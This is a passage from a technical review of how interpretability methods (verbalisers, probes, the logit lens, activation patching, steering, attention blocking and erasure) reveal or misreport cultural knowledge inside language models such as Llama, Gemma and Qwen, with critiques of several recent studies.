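| 33 | Letting the population grow without constraints |

None of the 34 descriptions mentions a culture, so the verbaliser does not add one to every question. From layer 16 on, several descriptions also have the right general subject. But none mentions mosquitoes or mortality, and the last is nearly the opposite of the model's answer. The hidden state evidently shapes the text, though specific claims in the text can still be wrong, including the name of the country in a cultural trace.

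The wrong cultures in the traces raise the same problem. For the CANDLE questions, the most common ones were:

| Country in the question | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma, 4 billion | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Japan, Italy, Basque | US, Maasai, Italy | Inuit, Japan, Mexico |
| Nepal | Japan, India, Tibet | US, Maasai, India | Inuit, India, Japan |
| Peru | Japan, Mexico, Spain | US, Maasai, Mexico | Inuit, Japan, Mexico |
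| South Korea | Japan, Asia, China | Japan, US, Maasai | Japan, Inuit, China |
| United States | Japan, UK, Africa | Maasai, UK, Japan | Inuit, Japan, France |

Some of these errors make sense. Nepal is close to India and Tibet, Peru shares a language with Mexico and Spain, and a Basque custom may well be Spanish, so the label is doubtful in that case. But each model also often names one culture that has little to do with the question. The most common wrong culture is Japan for nine of the ten countries in Llama, and the Inuit for nine of the ten in Ministral. In Gemma, the Maasai are among the five most common wrong cultures for all ten.

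These favourites could be cultural defaults of the models under study, in which case Ministral's hidden states for a question about sangria would contain something about the Inuit. The favourites could equally come from the verbalisers. Comparing the three models can't show which is true, because each has its own adapters, so the verbaliser changes whenever the model does. If the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model, as is usual with LatentQA, the two may also share defaults.

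Japan is the best candidate for a real default of the models under study. It is among the five most common wrong cultures in 28 of the 30 combinations of model and country. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) finds a lean towards Japan in language models' own answers, without any verbaliser. But a verbaliser is also a language model, and it may lean the same way when the hidden state contains little information. The Maasai and the Inuit are harder to explain as defaults of the models under study, since they recur for countries with no connection to them, such as Nepal. The Maasai recur this way only in Gemma's traces, while the Inuit are among the five most common wrong cultures for all ten countries in Ministral and for four in Llama.

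### The model's knowledge or the verbaliser's

Li and colleagues tested directly whether verbalisers convey anything that can come only from the model under study. They trained LatentQA verbalisers for Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B and used them on questions from earlier evaluations, such as which country a food comes from. As a baseline, they gave the same models the text of the prompt and no hidden states. Across six kinds of question, the Llama verbaliser and the text-only model were both right 64% of the time. For Ministral, the verbaliser was right 61% of the time and the text-only model 68%. On the food question, the Llama verbaliser scored 45% and the text-only model 58%.

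A verbaliser could therefore recover the word "injera" from a hidden state and supply "Ethiopia" from its own training. Li and colleagues showed that this is possible. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the prompt from the hidden states at layer 15, then had a model answer from the reconstruction alone. This scored 52% on the food question. Other researchers call this shortcut *text inversion*. CulTrace reads only the instruction tokens to make it harder.

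To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and trained a copy of Llama on their biographies, which the verbaliser never saw. They made several versions of this dataset, called PersonaQA. When a person's country, food and sport fitted the origin that the name suggested, the LatentQA verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and to zero when they invented the countries and foods too. The verbaliser was guessing people's culture from their names, since its answers on the shuffled version matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the model had learned.

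Li and colleagues also reversed the test by training the verbaliser, but not the model under study, on the invented facts. The verbaliser then named the right favourite food 45% of the time and the right country 12% of the time. They argue that a faithful verbaliser would have scored zero, but that is too strict, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and a guess would be right about one time in ten or more often. Guessing could therefore explain the 12%, but the 45% is hard to explain unless the verbaliser used what it had learned in its own training.

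The main reply came three months later in *Activation Oracles*, where Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier verbalisers were trained too narrowly. They added yes-or-no classification tasks and a task of predicting the words before or after the hidden states the verbaliser receives. They also rebuilt PersonaQA, whose original data was not public, with shuffled attributes. In three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with all the tasks. In Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%. These facts were not in the verbalisers' training data, so the improvement suggests that they read some of them from the hidden states.

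Karvonen and colleagues also note that the highest achievable score on this task may be low. The models they had trained on the biographies answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but did little better than chance on the same facts in yes-or-no form, so the facts may not be firmly encoded. In another test, where a model had learned to hint at a secret word without ever writing it, the verbaliser identified the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. Together, these results refute the strongest version of the objection, that verbalisers can only repeat the prompt or their own knowledge. Most of the answers are still wrong, however, and Karvonen and colleagues admit that the verbaliser often guesses because its training doesn't teach it to express uncertainty.

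Later tests found the same weakness. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the verbalisers' answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that the verbalisers invented details when pressed to be specific. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, trace part of the problem to the LatentQA data, which CulTrace also uses. Its questions ask for details of a complicated prompt that the hidden states may not contain, which teaches a verbaliser to guess. They replaced this data with questions about how the model's own reasoning continues after the point where the verbaliser reads it. This raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and all their changes together raised it to 0.435. The improved verbalisers still invented details frequently.

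### Ways to check a description

One simple check is to sample several descriptions of the same state and see whether they agree. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues kept only the answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed. That left 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those were right, compared with 46.6% without the filter. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that agreement over twenty samples gave the most reliable confidence estimates for free-text answers. When a researcher can list the possible answers, they recommend having the verbaliser score each one directly. That would suit CulTrace, which has ten cultures per dataset. But checking agreement only catches guesses that vary from sample to sample. If Ministral's verbalisers write "Inuit" by default, most of the samples may agree on it.

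Newer verbalisers learn without prepared questions and answers. In a *natural language autoencoder*, a verbaliser describes a hidden state in words and a second model tries to rebuild the state from the description. The closer the rebuilt state is to the original, the higher the verbaliser's reward. This reward applies to the description as a whole and does not check each claim. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four such verbalisers released by Anthropic. Another model could use their descriptions to answer questions about the original text with 79% to 86% accuracy, yet the text contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the individual claims.

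Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, explains how both can be true. He replaced single claims in the descriptions with false ones and measured how much worse the rebuilt state became. Only about 2% of the specific claims made a detectable difference. This is a lower bound, because the test missed many claims that did matter. Still, the rebuilt state clearly depended mostly on the general subject. If cultural traces behave the same way, "a traditional flatbread" is more trustworthy than "from Kenya". Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims with extensions such as reading several layers and positions at once, but found that long training can make these verbalisers worse at some of the auditing tasks they are meant for.

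Zhao and colleagues use one model to reconstruct the original text from the hidden state without seeing any question, and a separate model to answer questions from the reconstruction alone. This method scored 0.608 on their test, against 0.475 for LatentQA. It also helps researchers locate errors. If the reconstructed cafeteria question names Kenya, the mistake happened while reading the state. If the reconstruction correctly names Ethiopia but the final answer is still Kenyan, the answering model made the mistake. However, the reconstructing model is also a language model and can fill gaps with familiar countries.

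The most direct test for culture would adapt PersonaQA. A researcher could train Ministral on the customs of an invented country, leave the verbalisers unchanged, and ask about those customs. A description of the invented customs could then come only from Ministral's hidden states. If Ministral itself answered correctly but the description mentioned the Inuit, that would suggest the mention came from the verbaliser.

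### Less-documented cultures in the two versions

In the 2025 version, Yu and colleagues concluded that low-resource cultures are less susceptible to cultural bias, probably because models have learned little about them. They recommended giving models more knowledge of these cultures before trying to reduce bias. Their evidence was the low flattening score for Assam and Indonesia, and the results of multiple-choice questions with a tempting wrong option from a neighbouring country. The multiple-choice results don't support the conclusion, because the models chose the tempting option about as often in questions about low-resource cultures as in all questions. The rates were 19% and 20% for Llama, 21% and 20% for Qwen, and 19% in both cases for Aya.

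The grouping was also awkward. Yu and colleagues classified countries by the resources available for their most widely spoken language, so Algeria counted as high-resource because of Arabic, and Indonesia as mid-resource. But elsewhere in the same version, they named Ethiopia and Algeria as less-documented cultures that models may represent through the United States and Iran. When Llama wrongly answered a question about a low-resource culture, it also gave more attention to wrong options from high-resource countries than to other wrong options, which is hard to reconcile with low susceptibility.

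CulTrace's results seem to show more flattening of a less-documented culture, whereas the 2025 version had reported less. For Algeria, the right culture appears late and at few layers, which leaves more room for other cultures in the descriptions. Here too, the verbaliser could be the cause instead. It learned from text that mentions Algeria less often than Spain, so it may be slower to write "Algeria" even when the hidden state encodes it.

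The questions that Llama answered correctly could help decide between these explanations. If Llama gives an answer that fits Algeria and none of the other countries, information about Algeria must have reached the answer. If the verbaliser never names Algeria at any layer for such a question, the fault is in the verbaliser rather than in Llama's representation.

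## Testing by intervention whether the model uses what a layer holds

Probes, the logit lens and verbalisers don't change the model's computation, so they can't show whether the answer depends on the information they detect. Testing this requires changing something inside the model during a run and seeing whether the output changes. Researchers studying culture have replaced hidden states, added directions to them, blocked attention to chosen words and erased the states of chosen words.

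### Replacing one state with another

*Activation patching* needs two prompts that differ in the feature of interest, such as the cafeteria question asked about Japan and about Ethiopia. The researcher runs the question about Japan (the source) and saves the model's state at the last token after layer 15. The researcher then runs the question about Ethiopia (the target), replaces the state at the same token position and layer with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers continue as usual.

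If the model names a Japanese lunch after the patch, the later layers use something in that state that differs between the two countries. The test doesn't identify what, because the patch replaces all 4,096 numbers at once. If the answer is still "injera", the model may use information about the country anyway. The last token can attend to the word "Ethiopia" again at layer 16 and recover what the patch removed. Or information about the country may not have reached the last token by layer 15, so the patch swapped two nearly identical states.

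The design alone determines both ends of the curve of effect against depth. Before the first layer, the last token of a chat prompt is the same in both runs, so the patch changes nothing. After the last layer, only the normalisation and the unembedding remain, and at this position they act only on the patched state, so the first answer token has exactly the same probabilities as in the source run. This would happen with any source prompt, including one about arithmetic. An answer that flips when the last position is patched in the final layers therefore does not show where the model represents culture. The curve has to rise somewhere between the two ends, and only the layers in between can be informative.

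Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, used patching on Gemma-2-9B, a 42-layer model, to test whether a hidden state passes on a finished answer or a culture. Each question offers one American option and one from another country, such as whether the user is more likely to be called George or Sergey. The target prompt numbers the options 1 and 2, and the source prompt labels them A and B. If the model answers "1", the patched state has not changed its American answer. If it answers "B", the state has passed on the source run's finished answer, including the label. If it answers "2", the state has shifted the model's choice to Sergey, but the model still works out the label from its own prompt.

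Patches in early layers had little effect, and patches in late layers almost always produced the source's letter. In between, the model chose the local option under its own numbering. This effect rose at layer 23 and fell away at layer 30 (depths of 0.55 and 0.71). In one version of the experiment, the source was a translation of an English question. In another, both prompts were in the local language, but the source also stated where the user lived. The effect appeared at the same layers in both versions, though it was weaker when language was the only cue. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that the two cues may work through the same mechanism.

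The design does not distinguish a state that encodes "choose the second option" from one that encodes "choose the Russian name". In the example, the source prompt is a plain translation of the target prompt, which would keep the options in the same order, so both states would produce the answer "2" equally reliably. Reversing the options in one of the two prompts would distinguish them.

### Adding a culture direction

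*Steering* leaves the original state in place and adds a single vector v to it, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Veselovsky and colleagues computed v from the same questions with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". They averaged the last token's states over each group and subtracted one average from the other. Because both groups contain the same questions, the topics largely cancel, leaving what the sentence about Turkey adds. They then added v at one layer, only to the tokens the model was generating.

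Because patching had pointed to the middle layers, the steering experiments covered layers 15 to 30, with strengths from −2 to 2. Steering increased the share of local answers when applied at layers from about 19 to 28. This fits the patching result, but in both methods everything the later layers add can affect an early change, and a very late change leaves few layers to turn "Turkey" into an answer. For the same reason, steering or patching many features unrelated to culture might also have the largest effect in the middle layers.

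The table gives the share of local answers in the April 2025 preprint. The baseline is a question whose only cue is its language.

| Questions about | Language only | Vector from name questions | Vector from English prompts | Vector from translated prompts | Country named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's city | 42.6% | 66.7% | 68.5% | 79.7% | 100% |
| The user's name | 60.7% | 74.8% | 72.1% | 73.7% | 90.9% |
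| Food, drink, traditions and laws | 55.7% | 63.5% | 62.4% | 60.6% | 78.6% |
| CulturalBench, an existing set of cultural questions | 75.2% | 76.9% | 78.4% | 76.9% | 86.0% |

A vector derived only from questions about names raised local answers about cities by 24 points, so its effect does not depend on one task. Vectors from English prompts also worked when the researchers added them to prompts in other languages. The transfer is much weaker for questions that require knowledge of customs. The vector from translated prompts closes 65% of the gap to naming the country for cities and 43% for names, but only 21% for food and traditions and 16% for CulturalBench.

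One explanation is that the vector conveys only a rough location. When the researchers steered an English request for a traditional dance towards Turkey, the model described the dabke, a dance from the Levant. Steering towards Bangladesh gave Bharatanatyam, from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, and steering a recipe towards Russia gave Ukrainian borscht. A rough location would be enough for the model to choose Istanbul over Chicago, but not to describe what people in Turkey eat at a wedding.

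Veselovsky and colleagues also tested for a "universal" vector by averaging the vectors of all countries except the one under test. When they added it to questions in that country's language, local answers rose from 55.1% to 69.1% for Russia and from 59.7% to 63.8% for France. Since one of the two options was always American, the vector might only have steered the model away from the American option, so they repeated the test with five options from five countries. Local answers rose from 28.6% to 56.5% for Russia but only from 23.3% to 29.2% for France, while naming the country gave 91.4% and 86.0%. They call the evidence for a universal vector preliminary.

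They picked the layer and intervention strength that worked best for each country. If they reported scores on the same questions they used to make that choice, those scores are somewhat too high, just as the best score among many probes would be.

Successful steering shows that later layers respond to a direction when a researcher pushes the state along it. If steering fails, the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or strength, or a probe may be able to read the direction even though later layers ignore it. Xun's directions in the Pythia models failed in this way, and in most cases they moved the answer no more than random directions did.

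### Steering with sparse features

Khanuja and colleagues made their steering vectors from the sparse-autoencoder components that best predicted a statement's country. For each of the 22 countries, they averaged these components' activations over the country's statements and subtracted the average for the other 21. They converted the result into a vector with the autoencoder's decoder, which turns components back into a hidden state, and added the vector at every layer.

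One experiment used creative-writing prompts to compare steering, with no country in the prompt, against adding a sentence such as "I am from Thailand" without steering. Two language models judged which text was more faithful to the culture, and a disagreement counted as a tie. In Gemma-2-9B, the steered text won 48% of the comparisons, lost 24% and tied 28%. On rarity, or how uncommon the cultural details were, it won 53% and lost 17%. Combining steering with the sentence beat the sentence alone in 55% of comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rarity.

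For each country, they tested four steering strengths and chose the smallest that scored higher on average faithfulness than naming the country and kept fluency at 5 or more out of 10. They then compared steering at that strength with naming the country, again on faithfulness. Unless the two steps used different prompts, this gave steering an advantage. A fairer test would choose the strength on one set of prompts and run the comparison on another.

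The prompts come from Veselovsky and colleagues and include requests for a story about a boy and his kite and a description of a sunset. Neither requires a particular culture, so a text with more Thai details is likely to look more Thai to a judge, whether or not a Thai reader would find it natural. Khanuja and colleagues themselves warn that too much steering could produce caricatures.

The results vary a lot by country. In 25 comparisons per country, steering towards Thailand won 19 and lost 3, towards Egypt won 5 and lost 11, and towards Israel won 5 and lost 10. When the prompt also named the country, Egypt's record became 13 wins and 5 losses. The researchers suggest that for such countries the vector carries relevant knowledge but can't identify the country on its own, and they leave open why.

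They also measured how unevenly the model's texts are spread across countries, on an index where 0 means an even spread. Steering cut the index from 0.333 to 0.051, while naming the country cut it to 0.115. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the index compares each text's activations with the same country averages that supplied the steering vectors. Steering should therefore move the index even if readers noticed no difference in the texts.

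### What a probe predicts before the answer begins

Arif and colleagues have run the most complete set of interventions so far, combining probes, blocking and erasure on the same material. Their CultureLens prompts name a country and then state a false norm about it. The model *resists* if its advice still fits the documented norm. The researchers first tested whether the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model writes anything, predicts resistance.

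They scored the probe by AUROC, which is roughly the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen case of resistance above a randomly chosen case of compliance, so guessing gives 0.5. They put all cases that shared a norm sentence in the same fold so that the probe could not score well by memorising norms. They also gave the probe less information to see where its accuracy came from.

| What the probe sees | Llama, layer 16 | Gemma, layer 26 | Qwen, layer 36 |
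|---|---|---|---|
| The words of the prompt, without the model | 0.652 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| State after a prompt with the country but no norm | 0.622 | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| State after a prompt with the false norm but no country | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.844 |
| State after the full prompt | 0.791 | 0.841 | 0.917 |

The word baseline scores 0.139 to 0.234 below the full probe, so the wording of the prompt does not explain the result. The probe also does more than detect whether the model knows the norm, since it still scored 0.779 when the researchers tested it only on cases that Llama had answered correctly from the country alone.

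Most of the gain over the words comes from the false norm, and the country adds only 0.045 to 0.073. In the early layers, the probe does equally well with and without the country. The two results separate at layers 10 to 14 of 32 in Llama, 18 to 22 of 48 in Gemma and 28 to 34 of 64 in Qwen. From this depth on, the state at the last token reflects how the norm and the country combine.

This does not mean that the models use the country to check the norm. Adding the country to the prompt lowered Llama's resistance from 28.4% to 17.9%, apparently because a norm attached to a real place seems more credible. To look for a check more directly, Arif and colleagues calculated

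interaction = state(country and norm) − state(country) − state(norm) + state(neither)

This would be zero if the effects of the country and the norm simply added up. In Llama's early layers, the result for the true norm and the result for the false norm pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical directions. The similarity dropped at layers 10 to 14 and was 0.67 at layer 16. Llama's states therefore do distinguish a false norm from a true one once the country is known, and they show the conflict more clearly than its answers do. But the difference predicted Llama's resistance with an AUROC of only 0.575, compared with 0.731 in Qwen, the model that resists most.

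### Cutting the norm off from the answer

To test what the answer depends on, Arif and colleagues stopped every token after the user's message from attending to the norm's tokens in chosen layers. They set those attention scores to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into zero weights. The norm stayed in the prompt, and the model still processed it at its own positions, but in the blocked layers the later tokens could not draw information from those positions.

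They also used *erasure*, which overwrites the norm's tokens instead of blocking attention to them. After a chosen layer, they replaced the state at each of those tokens with the average state of the tokens describing the situation. From then on, those positions held no information about the norm, though other tokens kept whatever they had already copied. Erasure also works on Qwen, where most layers have no attention weights to block.

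The researchers chose the layers in an exploratory run on 200 cases, then tested Llama and Gemma on 400 new cases and Qwen on 200 of those. The middle band in the table is layers 12 to 15 in Llama and 18 to 23 in Gemma. For Qwen, "before" and "after" mean layers 24 and 36.

| What happens to the false norm | Llama resists | Gemma resists | Qwen resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.0% | 14.2% | 47.0% |
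| Blocked in every layer | 58.0% | 66.5% | |
| Blocked only in the middle band | 47.0% | 59.0% | |
| Erased before the band | 61.0% | 68.2% | 76.5% |
| Erased after the band | 26.2% | 21.8% | 54.5% |
| Left out of the prompt | 58.8% | 68.0% | |

Blocking the norm only in layers 12 to 15 of Llama recovered 73% of the effect of blocking it in every layer, and blocking it only in layers 18 to 23 of Gemma recovered 86%. Blocking a later band of the same width changed resistance by only 1.5 points in Llama and 2.2 in Gemma. Erasing the norm's positions after the first band also had little effect, because by then the model had already taken from them most of the information it needed for the answer.

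The band's share of the effect depends on the measure. For a quick search, the researchers used the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and the one that follows the false norm, and by that measure the band accounts for only about half of the total effect in both models. They therefore used the log-probabilities to choose where to intervene and drew their conclusions from the answers the models wrote.

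If blocking certain tokens in certain layers changes the answer, the answer depends on information that travels directly from those tokens in those layers. A null result is harder to interpret, because the information may take another path. When the researchers blocked the sentence naming the country, Llama's resistance fell by only 1.8 points, with an interval that includes zero. Llama may ignore the country in these cases, or the norm's tokens, which come later in the prompt, may attend to the country and carry that information forward. Resistance was also only 18% before blocking, so it had little room to fall. Similarly, if erasing a word's states after layer 20 changes nothing, either the model never used the word or its information had already passed to other tokens. Distinguishing the two requires erasing the word at several depths.

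In Llama, a few attention heads produce most of the effect. The band has 128 of these heads, separate units that each read from selected earlier tokens. Blocking the norm in eight heads, which the researchers had chosen using other cases, raised resistance to 46.5%, nearly as much as blocking it in all 128. Blocking it in eight random heads gave 20.5%. In Gemma, the eight best heads accounted for only about a fifth of the band's effect, so the function is much more spread out.

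These layers are where Llama uses a sentence already in the prompt to produce its answer, not necessarily where it stores knowledge about Thailand. The curves for true and false norms nearly coincide in all three models, so these layers process whatever the prompt states about a custom, whether or not it is true. To find where the model uses the country itself, a researcher would have to run the same blocking and erasure on the country's tokens in prompts that contain no norm.

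### Whether the knowledge was still there

The experiment indicates that a false norm overrides a model's knowledge rather than removing it. In cases that each model had answered correctly from the country alone, Llama's share of fitting answers recovered from 25.5% to 88.9%. Arif and colleagues raised Gemma's share from 17.6% to 85.7% by blocking the norm in every layer, and Qwen's from 53.3% to 93.4% by erasing it before the middle band. Blocking the norm only in the middle band raised the share to 66.0% in Llama and 73.2% in Gemma.

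Llama answered 58.0% of cases correctly with the norm blocked, almost the same as the 58.8% without any norm, but the individual answers differed more than these totals suggest. Of the 235 cases that Llama had answered correctly from the country alone, it got about 26 wrong once the norm was blocked. Of the 165 it had answered wrongly, it now got about 23 right. Blocking the norm is therefore not the same as never stating it. Information from the norm can still pass through later tokens in the user's message, and small differences can change an answer that was already close.

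Among the cases Llama had got wrong from the country alone, erasing the norm before the band produced fitting answers in 27.3%, while blocking it in all layers did so in 13.9%. Arif and colleagues take this as a sign that a wrong answer from the country alone doesn't always mean the model lacks the knowledge. The result could also be a side effect of the method. Erasure repeats an average of the situation's states across every position of a sentence. This never happens in ordinary text, and later layers may respond to it in ways unrelated to the norm.

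The same concern applies to the other interventions, since a patched state can clash with the rest of the target prompt and too strong a steering vector can push the state far outside its usual range. Khanuja and colleagues' fluency threshold catches the worst cases, but it checks only the text, not the state. A control that disturbs the model equally without touching the feature of interest gives better protection. As a control, Arif and colleagues blocked an equally long stretch of the situation text, which lowered Llama's resistance by 4.2 points and raised Gemma's by 0.8, both small changes next to gains of 40 and 52 points.

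### Adding a direction and taking it away

Even a well-controlled steering experiment leaves open whether the model uses the direction when nobody adds it. A vector for Turkey could influence the answer through components that play no part when a user simply writes "I live in Turkey". The opposite test is to remove the direction and see whether the behaviour disappears. With v scaled to length 1, the researcher subtracts the part of the state that lies along it:

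h′ = h − (h · v)v

If the prompt names Turkey and the model still gives Turkish answers after a researcher removes the direction from some layers, the model doesn't need the direction at those layers. Veselovsky and colleagues ran a similar test when they applied their vector at negative strengths, which made local answers rarer. But subtracting a vector can do more than remove the direction. It can also push the state towards the American answer, so a drop in local answers doesn't show that the model was relying on the vector.

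Arif and colleagues tested single sparse-autoencoder features in Qwen by both adding and removing them. One feature predicted whether Qwen would resist the false norm with an AUROC of 0.83, almost as well as the full state did. It was active in 89% of the answers that resisted the norm and 37% of those that didn't. If the feature also controlled resistance, switching it off should have made Qwen accept the false norm far more often.

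Removing the feature that best predicts Qwen's answer did not change how often the model resisted the false norm, which was 46.2% of 200 cases both before and after. Switching the feature on raised resistance to 49.5%, and tripling its value didn't raise it further. The interventions did reach the output, since they changed the wording of at least 83% of the answers. Arif and colleagues conclude that many directions carry the decision by these layers and that the single feature only reflects it. Erasing the false norm from Qwen's states before layer 24 raised resistance by 29.5 points, so the states at those positions do affect the answer.

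## Comparing where culture is encoded with where the answer appears

Chelombitko and colleagues tested 18 open models with 1.2 to 34 billion parameters on their grid of 27 mythological roles in ten traditions. They compared the results of linear probes, the logit lens and activation patching with the names the models produced. They conclude that the failure is "at readout, not at representation", meaning that the models distinguish the cultures internally but fail to output the right name.

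### Four measurements on one grid

At each model's best layer, the probe identified the tradition for 61% to 88% of the names, compared with 10% for guessing and 60% for a classifier that used only the letters of the names. The probe beat the letter classifier by a statistically significant margin in 17 of the 18 models. In the other, Gemma-4-E2B, it was ahead by one point. Before the first layer, the probes scored only 48% to 57%, so any gain over the letter classifier arises inside the network. The best layer varied widely, from layer 3 of 30 in one Gemma model to layer 8 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Each probe's score is the best from dozens of layers, while the letter classifier was tested only once, so the narrowest margins, such as Gemma-4-E4B's five points, are doubtful.

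Chelombitko and colleagues applied the lens to a different text, at the last token of a question such as "In Finnish mythology, what is the name of the smith of the gods?" They defined the onset layer as the first layer where the first token of the correct name ranked top for at least 5% of the entries (14 of 270). The onset layer was at a depth of 0.88 to 0.97, with a median of 0.96. Greek and Roman names appeared slightly earlier than the others.

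In the patching experiment, they copied the state from a question about one tradition (the source) into the same question about another (the target). They counted a flip when the first piece of the source tradition's name then scored higher than the first piece of the target's. The share of flips peaked at a median depth of 0.89, with a median peak of 75%.

Free answers scored much lower than the probes. A model got credit for an entry if at least three of five English wordings produced the right name. Scores averaged 26% and ranged from 9% to 43%.

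In Qwen-3.6-27B, the stock opening "Here" kept the names from appearing in the logit lens and also interfered with the patching. All 320 patched runs still led to "Here", and the preference between the two names stayed at its starting level of 45%. The study lists a 95% flip rate for this model, but that figure comes from applying the lens to unfinished sentences and checking whether the source tradition's name outscored the other one. The researchers did not replace any states in those runs, so only 17 models have a causal result.

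The artefact also affected the choice of measure. Under a stricter criterion that required the name to become the top token, the three Yi models showed no patching effect. When the measure compared two names instead, they reached 60% to 75%. This comparison is sensible but a weak test of knowledge, because "Ilmarinen" can outscore "Hephaestus" when neither is close to being the model's answer.

### The four cells

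For each entry, Chelombitko and colleagues combined the probe's result with the model's free answer:

| | Model gives the right name | Model gives a wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds the tradition | "Preserved": 5% to 24% | "DecodingSuppressed": 51% to 76%, mean 65% |
| Probe misses the tradition | "SurfaceLuck": 6% at most | "RepresentationallyFlat": 10% to 33%, mean 18% |

The top right cell, for entries that are recognised but not produced, is the largest in every model, and the argument depends on it. Its exact size is uncertain. The means of the two right-hand cells leave 17% of entries correctly named, but the study's headline figure is 26%, so the cells probably use a different scoring of the answers. This doesn't change which cell is largest, because if the probe is right for 79% of entries and the model for 26%, at least 53% are recognised but not produced.

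The label "suppressed" is harder to defend. The letter classifier gets 60% of the traditions right without any access to the model, so using it in place of the probe would put at least 34% of the entries in the "suppressed" cell. Those entries couldn't show that the model suppresses an answer, because the classifier doesn't use its hidden states. The "suppressed" cell will be large whenever the classifier's task is easier than the model's.

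### The argument and its premises

Chelombitko and colleagues state two premises, that a probe can decode the culture from the model's hidden states and that the model doesn't produce the culturally correct name. From these they infer that the loss happens between the representation and the output, and they locate it in the unembedding.

The premise about decoding is well supported for names. The researchers compared the probe, on the same folds, with a baseline that used only the letters of the names, and the probe's accuracy rose and then levelled off as they added training examples. But the probe reads a name that is already in the text, so its success doesn't show that the model encodes anything about Ilmarinen when someone asks for the Finnish smith god without naming him.

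The premise about production is also broadly right, but problems in the answer key make the failure look worse than it is. The grid gives Apollo as the Greek sun god and reserves Helios for the origin of the sun, so a model that answers "Helios" to the sun-god question is marked wrong. Another role is "the supreme sky god" in the study's text but "thunder-god's weapon" in its list of entries. The Greek answer is Zeus, a god, and the Indian answer is Vajra, a weapon, so one of them doesn't fit under either wording. Models almost never recovered roles that many figures could fill, such as "repeated transformation" or the taboo on looking at someone. Chelombitko and colleagues rescored all 48,568 answers under stricter rules and found that the ranking of models hardly changed, but stricter rules can't credit a correct answer that is missing from the key.

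The inference needs a third premise that the study does not state, namely that the decoded information and the missing name are the same piece of knowledge. But the probe's label covers only the tradition, and its states come from tokens that precede the role. A model that knows Ilmarinen is Finnish, but not that he is a smith, would pass the probe and fail the question without suppressing anything. The researchers report that wrong answers tend to be refusals, hedges or another plausible figure from the right tradition, as one would expect from a model that knows some Finnish names but not who does what. This fits poorly with their other claim, that the output collapses specific names onto dominant traditions such as the Greek one. When all five wordings failed, the wrong answers shared a first word only 1.1% of the time, whereas a fixed default such as Zeus would recur often.

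The other difference is that the probe predicts a tradition from a name, while the question requires the model to produce a name from a tradition and a role.

The lens and patching results don't explain the gap. The onset depends on the 5% of entries for which the right name reaches the top, and most models never reach 25% at any layer. It shows where successful answers appear but doesn't show where the failed ones were lost. The patching results rest on 20 pairs of questions, from five roles and four pairs of cultures, so one pair of questions moves the rate by five percentage points. The researchers patched every fourth layer, which is a quarter of the network at a time in the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B. In six models the peak falls in the final layer, where a patch at the last token reproduces the source run's output regardless of what the state contains.

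Chelombitko and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They expect that patching every layer would move the peak by a layer or two, and that a tuned lens would raise the probabilities without changing the order in which the culture and the name appear, but they did not test either prediction.

### Facts learned in one direction

Language models often learn a fact in one direction only. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". The experiments used invented celebrities so the models couldn't draw on earlier training. Some facts put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"), and others put the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne") (*Delving into the Reversal Curse*, 2024). A model trained on the first kind can describe Daphne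 Barrington but can't name the film's director.

Much writing about lesser-known mythologies puts the name first, as in "Ilmarinen is a smith in Finnish mythology." A model trained mainly on such sentences would connect the name to Finland and the forge but would still be unable to produce the name from a description of the smith. The question's hidden states would then not contain the right name, so the error could not come from the unembedding losing it. This is only a possibility, because we don't know how often the training text presents each tradition's figures in each order.

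*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B doesn't always give a valid inverse, so the analogy needs one correction. "Ilmarinen is Finnish" has no useful reverse, because "who is Finnish?" has dozens of answers. The proper inverse of the study's question would ask for both Ilmarinen's tradition and his role, but the probe covers only the tradition. The two tasks are therefore further apart than the two directions of an ordinary reversal.

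If the reverse direction is missing, the remedy is training. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. They trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping chosen strings such as names intact, and this greatly improved answers to reversed questions. Chelombitko and colleagues advise against relying on continued training, because they think it can't directly affect the "suppressed" cell. But if the model learned the fact in only one direction, training on text that states the role before the name should help that cell most. Retrieving documents would work under either explanation, because it puts the name into the prompt.

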